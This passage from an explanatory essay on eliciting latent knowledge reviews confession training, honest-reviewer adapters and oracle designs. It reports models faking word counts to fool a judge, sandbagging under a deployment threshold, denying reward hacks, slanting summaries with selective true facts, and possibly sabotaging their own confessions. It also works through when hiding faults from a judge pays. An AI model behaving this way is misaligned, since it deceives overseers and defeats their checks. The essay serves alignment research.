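The judge reads the confession before scoring it, which makes this approval training. The judge also has no known correct answer to check the confession against. OpenAI points out that if developers knew for certain that a model had broken a rule, they could penalise the violation directly and would not need a confession. The method depends on it being easier for the model to give a true account with evidence than a false one that satisfies the judge.

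If a model were penalised for admitting its faults, it could avoid the penalty by hiding them instead of correcting them. ML Safety Newsletter warns that using confessions to train away bad behaviour would select for dishonest AIs that misbehave, as well as for honest AIs that behave well.

OpenAI's separate rewards remove that incentive to hide things. But the model also has to get a higher reward for an admission than for a denial, and whether it does depends on what the judge can see.

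### What the tests found

OpenAI tested the model on tasks designed to provoke cheating, invented facts, broken instructions and scheming. On average, the model broke its instructions and then failed to admit it 4.4% of the time. This is a share of all responses, including those in which the model behaved well. If the model had misbehaved in 22% of responses, for example, it would have left a fifth of its misbehaviour unreported.

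In one task, a user asked for a letter from a chef trying a new sport, with sentences alternating between 12 and 18 words. In its reasoning, the model wrote that exact counting was hard and that it should approximate. It then put "(12)" or "(18)" after each sentence, regardless of the actual word count. In its confession, it reported that the letter did not meet the requirement.

OpenAI used such tasks to test the effect of a poor judge. A weaker model that was bad at counting scored both the answers and the confessions. As training went on, the answers fooled this judge more often, so their apparent accuracy rose while their true accuracy fell. But the confessions became more accurate under the same judge, until the model admitted nearly every failure.

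This is encouraging evidence about persuasive oracles, because a fallible judge scored both outputs and only the main answers became more misleading. But a judge can check a word count fairly easily once someone points out that it is wrong. Gabriel Wu, who co-wrote the follow-up, notes that the researchers did not repeat this experiment without the confession training, though he expects the confessions would have been much less accurate without it.

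Almost all the missed confessions came from real confusion, either because the instructions were ambiguous or because the model had not noticed its mistake. By ARC's definition, these are failures of ability, not failures to report latent knowledge. The researchers also analysed the errors the model made before any confession training and, according to Wu, found no intentional omissions. The training therefore had no deliberate concealment to remove in these tests, so its success is little evidence of whether it would make a secretive model honest. Wu argues that trying harder to find the right answer is, for most purposes, close to being more honest. That is reasonable for everyday use, but in ARC's problem the model has already found the right answer and the reporter still gives the wrong one.

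Some of the improvement may be stylistic. The training judge tended to score longer confessions higher, and these contain more sentences that a tester could read as an admission. On some tests, the model also became slightly more likely to admit to things it hadn't done. Wu doubts that the model simply learned what the training judge rewarded, because the tests used a different judge, which checked for one particular kind of misbehaviour in each.

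Barak and colleagues later compared confessions before and after a somewhat improved version of the training. When the model had misbehaved, training made it more likely to name the instruction it had broken, whereas before it had often said it was unsure. On one test, training seemed to make the model less likely to confess. The prompt warned that developers would not deploy a model that scored above 50%, which tempts a model to give wrong answers on purpose. In most of the missed confessions, the model admitted submitting wrong answers but did not say it had done so to avoid exceeding the threshold.

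Barak and colleagues call these cases borderline. A commenter on their forum post found them more worrying, because other experiments had shown that this motive affected a model's behaviour. A co-author agreed that confessions are better at revealing what a model did than why, and wrote that finding out why generally takes an experiment, such as running the same prompt without the warning. This is an important weakness for ELK, because anyone with the answer key could have established that the answers were wrong but could only have guessed at the reason.

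Confessions also depend on someone asking about the right thing. Barak and colleagues expect that a model might answer questions honestly and still leave out a problem that nobody thought to ask about. The model might mention such a problem unprompted in its written reasoning. In their early comparison, monitors that read confessions often did worse than monitors that read the reasoning, although many of the tests concerned the influence of a hint or a bias, not wrongdoing. But confessions still worked when the model wrote no reasoning.

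### When admitting pays

Barak and colleagues argue that an honest confession is the "path of least resistance". Suppose a model facing a hard programming task has a 10% chance of passing the tests with a real solution and a 50% chance of passing them with a trick. Training favours the trick. In the confession, the model could deny the trick and perhaps fool the judge half the time. But it could instead show how the trick works, which is much easier for the judge to confirm than the correctness of a whole program. If the judge accepts the honest confession more than half the time, it earns more reward on average than the denial.

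A commenter objected that confession training will stop working in the cases ELK is about, where an AI does something that is hard for a person to notice. If the AI reports "this is fine", checking the report is as hard as checking the original work. The AI might report this because it is scheming, or because it is a human simulator, trained to say what a person would conclude from signals that are easy to measure. The commenter accepts that confession training can help while AIs are bad at predicting which false statements will go undetected. They compare it to *Open consultancy*, a proposal to let an AI choose which answer to argue for and train it to argue as convincingly as possible.

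The AI could also admit to a few trivial faults and leave out the serious one. The commenter supposes that the judge has a 0.1% chance of noticing some subtle tampering, and a 5% chance of misunderstanding an honest explanation of it and marking the confession down. Let d be the chance that the judge detects the omission and m the chance that the judge misunderstands the explanation. If a confession scores 1 unless one of these things happens, in which case it scores 0, then leaving out the tampering scores 1 − d on average and explaining it scores 1 − m. Confession pays when

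m < d

With the commenter's figures, silence scores 99.9% and honesty 95%, so training favours silence. Barak and colleagues' programming example follows the same rule with a d of 50%. The two sides therefore disagree mainly about which numbers will apply to more capable models. Under this rule, even an explanation that is easy to check can score lower than silence. If the judge misunderstood the explanation only 1% of the time, silence would still score higher, because the judge notices the omission only once in a thousand cases.

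One of the authors replied that they were exploring ways to give the judge more computing time than the model it judges, and to penalise heavily any confession that leaves out tampering or a judgement call. Suppose that a detected omission costs P times as much as a misunderstood explanation. Confession then pays when

m < P × d

With the same figures, P has to be above 50, or above 50,000 if the judge would notice only one omission in a million. Honest models would also receive penalties that large whenever the judge wrongly suspected them of hiding something.

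The critic suggested a bonus for the worst fault that a model accurately confesses. If the judge pays a bonus B on top of the usual score whenever the explanation is understood, the honest confession averages (1 − m)(1 + B), which is higher than the score for silence when

B > (m − d) / (1 − m)

In the example, a bonus of about 5% of the normal score would be enough. The critic thought that bonuses could probably work for faults that the judge has more than a 20% chance of understanding. But at exactly 20%, the bonus B has to be about 4. An innocent model would then score 1 for truthfully reporting no serious fault and 5 for convincing the judge that it had committed one, so a false confession would score higher on average if the judge believed it more than a fifth of the time. Training would then favour a persuasive oracle that falsely argued it was guilty.

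The authors mainly defend the method by arguing that a model won't be certain what it can get away with. One of them conceded that an AI that could predict this perfectly may well learn to make false statements, but thought that a less certain one would do better to confess, since it can supply the evidence. Uncertainty alone isn't enough, because staying silent is still the better strategy if the average chance of detection is below m, the chance of being misunderstood. Uncertainty does help when the model can't tell which omissions are easy to detect. Suppose the judge would notice half of all omissions 50% of the time and the other half 0.1% of the time. If the model can't tell which is which, its average chance of detection is about 25%, well above a 5% chance of being misunderstood, and it does best to confess everything. Once it can tell them apart, it does best to confess the first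 kind and hide the second. Greater capability can therefore make the confessions less honest even if the judge stays the same.

Another commenter proposed planting opportunities to cheat. If developers build a subtle loophole into a task, they know what an honest report would contain and can reward the model for reporting something that no ordinary judge would find. In effect, this raises d to nearly 100% on those tasks. The critic answered that the honesty would still have to carry over to loopholes nobody had planted, and that a capable AI might recognise the planted ones. The critic thought this could be a serious problem with AIs that scheme competently, but perhaps not with AIs of roughly human ability.

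### Telling the model about its judge

If some judges notice more than others, developers can also tell the model which kind is evaluating it, as in evaluation-conditioned training. Harris and colleagues used this method to reduce sycophancy on addition problems by describing a stricter judge than any used in training. They present it as a possible way to draw on latent knowledge, since a model may have some idea of what an ideal judge would want even if it was never trained with one.

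They also tested the method on political bias. They trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on responses written from one of four standpoints, ranging from strongly progressive to strongly conservative, and named the standpoint in each prompt. They then gave the model pairs of requests from opposite sides of the same issue, using the label "unbiased", which had not appeared in training. An AI grader rated 64.8% of the response pairs as even-handed, compared with 49.8% for a model trained without labels. A model trained with shuffled labels scored 49.4%, so the improvement came from accurate labels and not just from longer prompts.

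The original model, which had never seen the biased responses, scored 82.0%, although it refused requests more often. Evaluation-conditioned training therefore undid slightly less than half of the damage. Harris and colleagues also caution that the grader came from the same model family as the model that wrote the training responses, and might have favoured that model's style.

The political test was easier than ARC's problem in one respect, because the standpoints in training lay on both sides of the neutral one and the model could become more balanced by moving towards the middle. In ARC's problem, everyone watching the vault's video would make the same mistake, so averaging their views wouldn't reveal the photograph over the lens. Planted loopholes might supply a judge who isn't fooled, because developers could truthfully describe the judge in those tasks as knowing every trick. They would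 then use the same description when asking the model to confess about a real task. The model might still learn that this description appears only in tasks with planted loopholes.

### Whether models already contain an honest persona

Another defence of confessions relies less on the judge. A commenter argued that ARC's problem seems to assume that training creates an AI's behaviour almost from scratch, so that flaws in the rewards become flaws in the behaviour. But a language model first learns to predict text, which teaches it to imitate many kinds of people, including honest and deceitful ones. On this view, later training mostly strengthens or weakens these personas. If one of them is inclined to report honestly on everything it has done, rewarding it in a variety of situations might make it dominant, and occasionally rewarding a deceitful persona by mistake would not matter much. As evidence,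 the commenter pointed out that people who rate AI answers report incomplete instructions and unrealistic time limits, yet the resulting models still do well on many tasks.

An entrant in ARC's contest replied that language models tolerate noisy feedback but not biased feedback. Noise pushes training in no consistent direction, while the errors at issue in ELK consistently favour the simulator, like the labels in which people mistook a reflection for the diamond. In the entrant's example, if good relationship advice wins approval 80% of the time and an exact imitation of what Reddit users would write wins it every time, training produces the imitation.

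On this account, the honest persona can win only if it starts with an advantage, and the contestant saw arguments on both sides of whether it does. Later training generally rewards good behaviour, including honesty. But a huge part of a model's early training is predicting what a person would write after reading a text, and the model hardly ever has to report on its own activations.

Another participant thought that varied judges would solve much of this. Unlike an honest reporter, a simulator has to guess what each judge knows and how the judge will check, and it will sometimes guess wrong. Varied judges would work against simulation wherever they are hard to predict, but they would not help with tampering that every judge misses, because the simulator could then predict all of them correctly.

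It is also unclear what an honest persona would know. An honest person who watched the vault's video would sincerely report that the diamond was there. A persona learned from the writing of honest people might do the same, and would then give the human simulator's answer without intending to deceive. To do better, it would have to use what the rest of the model had worked out. The commenter who proposed the idea hoped that training would connect the persona to that knowledge.

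### A reviewer inside the model

Dietz, Wale and colleagues (2026), in *Split Personality Training*, tried to build such a persona and connect it to the model's knowledge. They put it in an *adapter*, a small set of additional weights that developers can switch on and off. The model first answers with the adapter off. Developers then switch it on, and the honest persona reviews the answer and ends with a verdict of "pass" or "fail". Confession training changes the weights that produce the main answers, but training the persona doesn't affect those answers, so developers can make the persona as cautious as they like.

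Dietz and colleagues recognised that this training could produce something very like a human simulator. They warn that if someone who saw only the answer could have written the reviews, the model's easiest strategy is to simulate that person. They therefore gave the AI reviewer, Claude Sonnet 4.5, information that such a person would lack. For each task, the reviewer wrote a neutral set of instructions and a second set that encouraged a particular fault, such as being too kind about a user's essay. They then showed it the model's answers under both sets and which set had produced each answer. The dataset contains 28,321 examples from six models, on 11 topics including sycophancy and fabricated statistics.

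The main test used a Llama model with 70 billion parameters. Other researchers had used a method developed at Anthropic to train it to exploit made-up quirks of a reward model, such as higher scores for country populations in parentheses, and to deny doing so. Half the answers under review showed one of these quirks.

| Reviewer | Faulty answers it failed | Clean answers it passed |
|---|---|---|
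| The secretive model, without the adapter | 0.0% | 100.0% |
| An ordinary Llama model of the same size | 46.1% | 98.3% |
| The honest persona, best version | 96.6% | 95.3% |

The persona's written reviews often named the quirk. One version did almost exactly as well even though Dietz and colleagues had left reward hacking and related topics out of its training. This supports the view that a general habit of honest reporting can carry over to new subjects. On a smaller model, the persona was right 90.6% of the time on topics outside its training, compared with 81.0% for a linear probe. However, Dietz and colleagues trained each version of the large model only once and reported the best result from two to four prompts.

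The persona could have earned its high score without access to the main model's reasons for writing a particular sentence. It shares most of its weights with the main model, including whatever those weights learned about the quirks, so it could have read the finished answer as an outsider would and checked it for those quirks. That still reveals latent knowledge. In the vault example, however, knowing what to look for would not help a reviewer who could see only a perfectly faked video.

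In some versions, the adapter stayed off while the model processed the answer, so the persona received the internal states that the main model had produced. Dietz and colleagues expected this to make reports more accurate, but overall accuracy fell from 96.0% to between 84.8% and 87.3%. This suggests that the persona's success did not come mainly from access to the main model's exact internal states. The result is not decisive, because keeping the adapter off also prevented the persona from learning how best to read those states.

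The persona was also very bad at detecting fabricated statistics unless its training included examples of them. Dietz and colleagues suggest that a model may invent a number without representing it as false anywhere, in which case it has no hidden knowledge to report. This is a serious gap for detecting persuasive wrong answers, since invented evidence is one of the easiest ways to make them convincing. A persuasive oracle that habitually made up a reading from the vault's scale might not report the fabrication when reviewing its own answer.

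The persona can also be a target of persuasion. Dietz and colleagues used an automated tool to look for prompts that would make the main model produce harmful content and the persona approve it. When the tool attacked only the main model, the persona did not approve the harmful content in any of 30 attempts. When it attacked the persona directly, it succeeded after about four attempts on average, mostly with role-play about hypnosis. Adding the sentence "I note I am being jailbroken" to the request for a review protected a Qwen model through 50 further attempts but made no difference to a Gemma model.

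These attacks came from the user's side of the conversation, but one of the OpenAI authors raised the possibility in the forum discussion that a model's own answer could contain similar material. The author hoped that training could make honest confession a reflex, much as it could make a model always put an exclamation mark after the word "apple". A model that had learned it has this reflex might try to defeat it by adding text to its answer that would make its later confession inaccurate. The author said that nobody yet knows how to prevent this, but that it would be significant progress if models had to do this to cheat.

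## What honest answers would leave unsolved

If one of these methods worked and gave the vault's owner a direct translator, the owner could ask whether the diamond was on its pedestal and believe the answer, whatever the camera showed. Some kinds of persuasion would still work, because they don't require a false answer to any question the owner would think to ask.

### Questions with plain answers

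The Alignment Research Center (ARC) aims only for *narrow elicitation*: honest answers to questions that people already understand and whose correct answer a well-informed person would find unambiguous. A comment in ARC's announcement thread describes these roughly as the answers people would give if the sensors were working as intended. The reporter doesn't have to teach anyone new concepts or settle borderline cases. Christiano and colleagues also accept that important things may happen that people have no way to ask about.

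"Eliciting Latent Knowledge" focuses mainly on why things look normal. A man on camera may look well because nothing has happened to him, or because somebody has replaced him with an actor or a video. The reporter must not give the ordinary explanation when it is false, but it need not describe what happened instead.

In one of ARC's examples, a man named Bob has tiny machines in his brain. Alice asks him for a random number between 1 and 10, and he says 7 because the machines nudged a neuron. ARC would accept "randomness" as the explanation, since people have no better account of such choices. Alice then asks for the capital of France, and he says "Paris". If the machines have replaced the part of his brain that recalls facts, it would be plainly wrong to report that he answered from what he learned at school.

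Christiano and colleagues think there is a good chance that narrow elicitation is enough to deploy powerful AI safely. If AI keeps people safe and gives them time to grow wiser, they can let their future selves answer the hard questions about what they want. Borderline cases also matter less than one might expect, because if it has become unclear whether people are alive and healthy, something has already gone wrong.

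"Eliciting Latent Knowledge" sketches how people's future judgement could guide an AI. A person looks at the futures the AI is considering and picks the version of themselves, one day ahead, whose judgement they would most trust. To choose, they ask plain questions, such as whether that version has eaten. The chosen version picks a successor in the same way, and so on for a long time. The AI then takes the action that it predicts the last person in the chain would like. It doesn't need to know in detail what that person will value, as long as it keeps people safe and gathers resources for them to use later.

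A small unnoticed change at any step carries over to all later steps. If each day brought a 1 in 10,000 chance of such a change, the chance of at least one over ten years would be about 31%. Christiano and colleagues reply that people already run this risk by living from day to day. That is true, but in ordinary life few of the influences on a person come from a powerful search for ways to change their mind.

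### An advertisement for paperclips

Christiano and colleagues give an example of such a search. A brilliant marketer who wants the world to contain as many paperclips as possible picks a ten-second advertisement for someone to watch. Five years later, that person decides that paperclips are wonderful and devotes their time to making them. Looking back, they see nothing wrong with how they reached this view.

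A direct translator would not help. It could truthfully confirm that the person watched the advertisement, that nobody threatened them and that they are in good health. People don't understand how the advertisement works, so its effect looks random to them. Christiano and colleagues concede that narrow elicitation can't distinguish noise from a clever plan that works for reasons nobody understands.

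One proposal relies on how rarely an advertisement would persuade someone that a world devoted to paperclips is good. Before seeing any advertisement, the person has no strong preference about which one to watch. The AI can predict what they would come to believe after watching each one. Nearly all of these possible versions of the person would think a world devoted to paperclips is bad, so the AI should give little weight to the one that disagrees. The proposal doesn't require anyone to understand the manipulation or even know that it happened.

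Suppose there are 1,000 advertisements and only one wins support for the paperclip world. If the AI gives each resulting future equal weight, average support is 0.1%. But if it weights each future by its probability, and it is 99% sure the marketer will choose that advertisement, support is at least 99%. The AI therefore has to consider what the marketer could have done, not what the marketer will probably do. Christiano and colleagues say that nobody knows whether an AI could answer such questions, even with a solution to narrow elicitation, and that this may remain an open problem.

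The method also assumes that manipulation is rare among the alternatives. If the marketer could make 600 of the 1,000 advertisements work, the average would favour paperclips. Averaging also discounts good influences when they are rare, such as the one lecture in a thousand that contains a correct argument the person has never met. The method detects when a conclusion depends heavily on what the person happened to encounter, which is a reason for suspicion but doesn't make the conclusion wrong.

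Christiano and colleagues raise a similar difficulty. People may stay sane only in air of a certain composition, and slowly lose their judgement in most others. An AI that averaged over many atmospheres would conclude that losing one's judgement was the normal result of thinking. Christiano and colleagues would therefore let the AI favour conditions close to those people are adapted to. This seems reasonable for air but less useful for arguments, since any new argument is unfamiliar, even a correct one.

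The AI may also find it easier to make future people satisfied than to serve them well. ARC's answer is to have people in one possible future evaluate another. Suppose that honest work would earn a rating of 7 out of 10 from anyone, while manipulation would earn 10 from the people it had affected and 3 from everyone else. Manipulation then rates higher than honest work if people rate the future they live in, but lower if unaffected people rate both. However, if a share s of the evaluators have been manipulated in the same way, manipulation's average rating is 3 + 7s, which exceeds 7 once s is above 57%.

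Having a future evaluated by people who don't live in it removes the AI's reward for manipulating those who do, provided that most evaluators are unaffected. But the evaluators still have to learn about that future from the AI. Christiano and colleagues suggest a debate between two AIs, each supporting its predictions with a direct translator's answers. Each AI would still choose which true answers to bring up.

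### Choosing among true statements

Suppose the vault's owner is deciding whether to leave the diamond there for another year, and asks an oracle what they should know. Many answers would be honest, so the question falls outside narrow elicitation. The owner starts at even odds that the vault is safe enough, and the oracle knows six relevant facts. Three are favourable (for example, the locks are new), and learning any one of them doubles the owner's odds. The other three are adverse (for example, a guard failed a test), and each divides the odds by three. All these numbers are invented.

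The owner has odds of 8 to 27 that the vault is safe enough, or 23% confidence, after hearing all six facts, but odds of 8 to 1, or 89%, after hearing only the favourable ones. If the company that runs the vault rewards the oracle whenever the owner renews, and the owner renews with a probability equal to this confidence, the oracle earns a much higher expected reward by giving the selective answer. Penalising false statements doesn't change this, however large the penalty, because both answers contain only true statements.

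Approval training can produce the same behaviour even if nobody cares about renewals. Suppose the judge rejects any answer containing a false statement and approves any other answer with a probability equal to their resulting confidence that the vault is safe or that it is unsafe, whichever is higher. The full answer leaves an undecided judge 77% sure that the vault is unsafe, while the adverse facts alone leave the judge 96% sure. The oracle therefore omits the favourable facts, and the judge reaches the right conclusion with too much confidence. If the judge starts with odds of 9 to 1 that the vault is safe, the full answer leaves them 73% sure that it is safe, while the favourable facts alone leave them 99% sure, so the oracle omits the adverse facts. In both cases, the full answer is less likely to be approved than either one-sided answer.

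A direct translator helps an owner who knows what to ask. After the favourable answer, the answer to one plain question about an adverse fact lowers the owner's confidence from 89% to 73%, a second answer lowers it to 47%, and a third to 23%. But an owner who has never thought of testing the guards will not ask about the test.

ARC's averaging could expose the selection too. There are 20 ways to pick three facts from the six, and on average they leave the owner 39% confident. Only one of them, the all-favourable answer, takes the owner above 60%, and it takes them to 89%. Confidence that depends so much on which facts were picked should make the owner suspicious. But somebody first has to list the facts the oracle could have mentioned, and an oracle that wrote the list could fill it with favourable trivia.

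Models distort the facts in ways that such a list would miss. In *JANUS*, Giannouris, Kabir and Ananiadou (2026) gave 12 models, including GPT-5.4, three favourable and three adverse facts about each of 160 decisions. Each model wrote one neutral summary and one for an institution with a goal, such as selling a financial product. The goal hardly changed which facts appeared. Models included 99.6% of the adverse facts in the neutral summaries and 98.5% in the others. But favourable facts moved ahead of adverse ones by about 11 percentage points on average. Every model's wording also shifted towards the goal, by an average of 0.2 on a scale where a neutral statement scores 0 and a favourable one scores 1. For example, a maximum cost of $8,900 might become "just $8,900".

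Giannouris and colleagues found that neither larger models nor models that reason before answering were consistently more neutral. Most models showed almost no distortion when summarizing legal matters. The models got their goals from instructions rather than training, so the experiment shows what they readily do when given a goal, but not whether approval training gives them one.

People and AIs that are free to lie seldom mislead using only true statements. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026), persuaders used misleading true statements without any false ones in 51 of 3,563 conversations. This is weak reassurance, because a judge who penalises lies leaves misleading true statements as the remaining way to deceive. A penalty for misleading statements would also be hard to apply, since the people labelling the conversations agreed less on this category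 than on any other.

Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) examined how persuasive an AI can be when its claims are accurate in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, an expanded version of their study of conspiracy theories. In the quarter of conversations where the AI promoting a theory made the most accurate claims, belief still rose by 10.7 and 11.5 points in the two experiments without an instruction to be truthful, and by 5.1 points in the one with it. They distinguish the local truth of each claim from the global truth of the conclusion. In a new experiment, GPT-5.2 usually argued against the theory it was told to promote, and belief fell by 14 points. Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3 Pro and Grok 4 mostly complied. Developers can therefore build a model that resists promoting false conclusions, at least when it can already identify them as false.

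Readers' existing knowledge also limits what selective disclosure can make them believe. *Causal Persuasion* (2026) analyses a sender who chooses which true data to disclose to a reader with a mistaken theory of what causes what. The sender can sometimes discredit that theory and replace it with another mistaken one. But if the reader's data already rule out a direct link between two things, no further disclosure can convince the reader that one exists.

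### An oracle scored when nobody reads it

Another remedy is to remove the reward for influencing readers. Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017), in *Safe Uses of AI Oracles*, describe a *counterfactual oracle*, which earns a reward only on rare, random occasions, called erasures, when nobody sees its answer. After an erasure, an automatic system waits for the outcome and scores the answer against it. On all other occasions the oracle gets a reward of 0 and shuts down before anyone reads its answer.

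Let F be the quantity in question, such as a company's profit, and o the oracle's answer. Let I be 1 if there is an erasure and 0 otherwise. One suitable reward is

R = −I × (F − o)²

If I is 0, the reward is 0 whatever the reader does. If I is 1, there is no reader, so the answer can't affect F. The oracle does best by giving the average value of F in the case where nobody reads its answer:

o\* = E(F | I = 1)

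Armstrong and O'Rourke tested this with a small neural network that predicted the profits of 26 fictional companies. When people could read a prediction, the profit became 70% of what it would otherwise have been plus 60% of the prediction. For a company that would have earned 6, the counterfactual oracle learns to predict 6, but the company earns 7.8 once people read that prediction. An oracle scored on what happens after people read its answer would score better by predicting 10.5, because the company would then earn exactly 10.5.

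So the counterfactual oracle's answer is often wrong about the world in which people read it. This is an advantage for warnings. *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (2021) points out that people who ask about future risks want predictions they can prevent from coming true. But according to *Fundamental Impossibility Results in AI Safety* (2026), *performativity*, the effect of a prediction on what it predicts, remains a basic difficulty for oracles in general.

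The design removes the incentive for both false reassurance and selective truth, since neither can raise the score when no one reads the answer. But the score must then come from something other than a reader's opinion. To learn whether a treatment works, people must try it after an erasure. In the vault, the automatic system could score the oracle against a scale or a camera, but if the AI's plan makes those instruments give false readings, the oracle that scores best is the one that predicts the false readings.

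### When a person supplies the missing score

If no instrument can settle a question, a person might answer it instead. In *Contest*, Stuart Armstrong (2019) offered $1,000 for good questions to put to such oracles, and an entrant called evhub proposed a way to do this. After an erasure, a person answers the question without seeing the oracle's answer, though they may consult the oracle on other questions. A program then measures the distance between the two answers, and the oracle scores higher the closer they are.

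This trains the oracle to imitate the person, so if a photograph over the lens would fool the person, the oracle scores best by answering "yes, the diamond is there". Erasing the answer removes the incentive to persuade the person but not the incentive to act as a human simulator. Letting the person read the oracle's answer before scoring it would bring back approval training on the only occasions used for training.

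Wei Dai (2019), in *Counterfactual Oracles = online supervised learning with random selection of training episodes*, equates the human-scored version with counterfactual oversight, an earlier proposal of Christiano's. Christiano explains in *Counterfactual oversight vs. training data* that people randomly choose which cases to label only after the system has acted. The system can't tell in advance which cases they will label, so one that does well in training must also do well in use.

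This guarantee creates a problem for eliciting latent knowledge. ARC's training set contains only cases that people understand, so the two reporters fit it equally well. A random subset also contains cases that fool people. If 20 of 10,000 erasures involve successful tampering, the resulting wrong labels give the human simulator the 208-bit advantage calculated earlier. A reporter then does well in use by continuing to match the judge, including the judge's mistakes. Perfect labels would remove this advantage, but training could still produce a human simulator, as Friedl and colleagues proved.

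An oracle's answers can also be persuasive because of what it imitates. Wei Dai proposed in a contest entry that the oracle predict the most highly rated future posts on an AI safety forum. Another participant asked what would happen if a different AI would have written some of those posts to manipulate people. An accurate oracle would reproduce them. It would also reproduce human posts that earned votes by being convincing, so readers could get persuasive falsehoods from an oracle that had no incentive to persuade them.

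In the contest's comments, Christiano objected to a broader habit of reasoning from incentives. A lack of reward for manipulation doesn't prove that a trained model won't manipulate, so he wanted arguments about which models training would find. The erasure design partly meets this standard, because if only unread answers change the model, training never strengthens a habit for having swayed a reader. But the trained model may still pursue something other than its score on erasures, which Wei Dai lists as an open problem.

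### An oracle with a short list of answers

Armstrong and O'Rourke's other design, the *low-bandwidth oracle*, lets people read every answer but makes the oracle choose from a short list of answers considered safe. At the extreme, the list is only "yes" and "no". Such an oracle can't invent a reading from the vault's scale, but it can still give a false answer that the judge already believes. If the judge's opinion determines the score, the oracle is rewarded for that answer, just as a human simulator is.

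The list of possible answers has to stay short even when answers are combined. If 5 bits is the longest safe message, one oracle can choose among 32 answers. Two oracles that each supply half of a 10-bit answer can choose among 1,024, and some of the combinations may be dangerous. Armstrong and O'Rourke therefore want people to score each answer before asking for the next, and the oracle to maximize only its current reward. The effect of selective true answers can also accumulate. An oracle that picks one of the six facts about the vault can at most double the owner's odds that the vault is safe, but three such answers can bring the odds back to 8 to 1.

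Armstrong and O'Rourke suggest using this oracle even where the judgement of success is "entirely subjective". For example, to choose a research team to fund, people would fund the oracle's choice and another team picked at random, then reward the oracle if they judged its choice to have done better. *Contest* describes the same arrangement as deferring to the judgement of people's future selves.

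This works only as well as the judgement of whose work is better. Suppose one team would do better work than a random rival 70% of the time but look better only 60% of the time, while another would do better work 40% of the time but look better 75% of the time. The oracle names the second team because it is more likely to look better. The oracle has therefore chosen a team that will write something persuasive, without doing so itself, much as the vault's planner chose the photograph.

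Of the remedies below, only a counterfactual oracle scored by measurement removes the incentive for all three failures. It needs an instrument that nobody can fool, and the vault's owner doesn't have one.

| Remedy | Blocks simulating the judge? | Blocks false persuasion? | Blocks selective truth? |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC's penalties on the reporter | Not reliably | Not reliably | No |
| Probe on a frozen model | Not reliably | Yes, unless someone selects for its output | Only on the question it answers |
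| Direct translator, if someone could train one | Yes | Yes, on plain questions | Only if the reader asks about what is missing |
| Averaging over futures, with separate evaluators | No, it needs a direct translator first | Partly | Partly |
| Counterfactual oracle scored by measurement | Yes, but it may simulate the instrument | Yes | Yes |
| Counterfactual oracle scored against human labels | No | Yes, unless it imitates persuasive people | Yes, with the same exception |
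| Low-bandwidth oracle scored by people | No | Blocks false arguments but not false answers | Partly |
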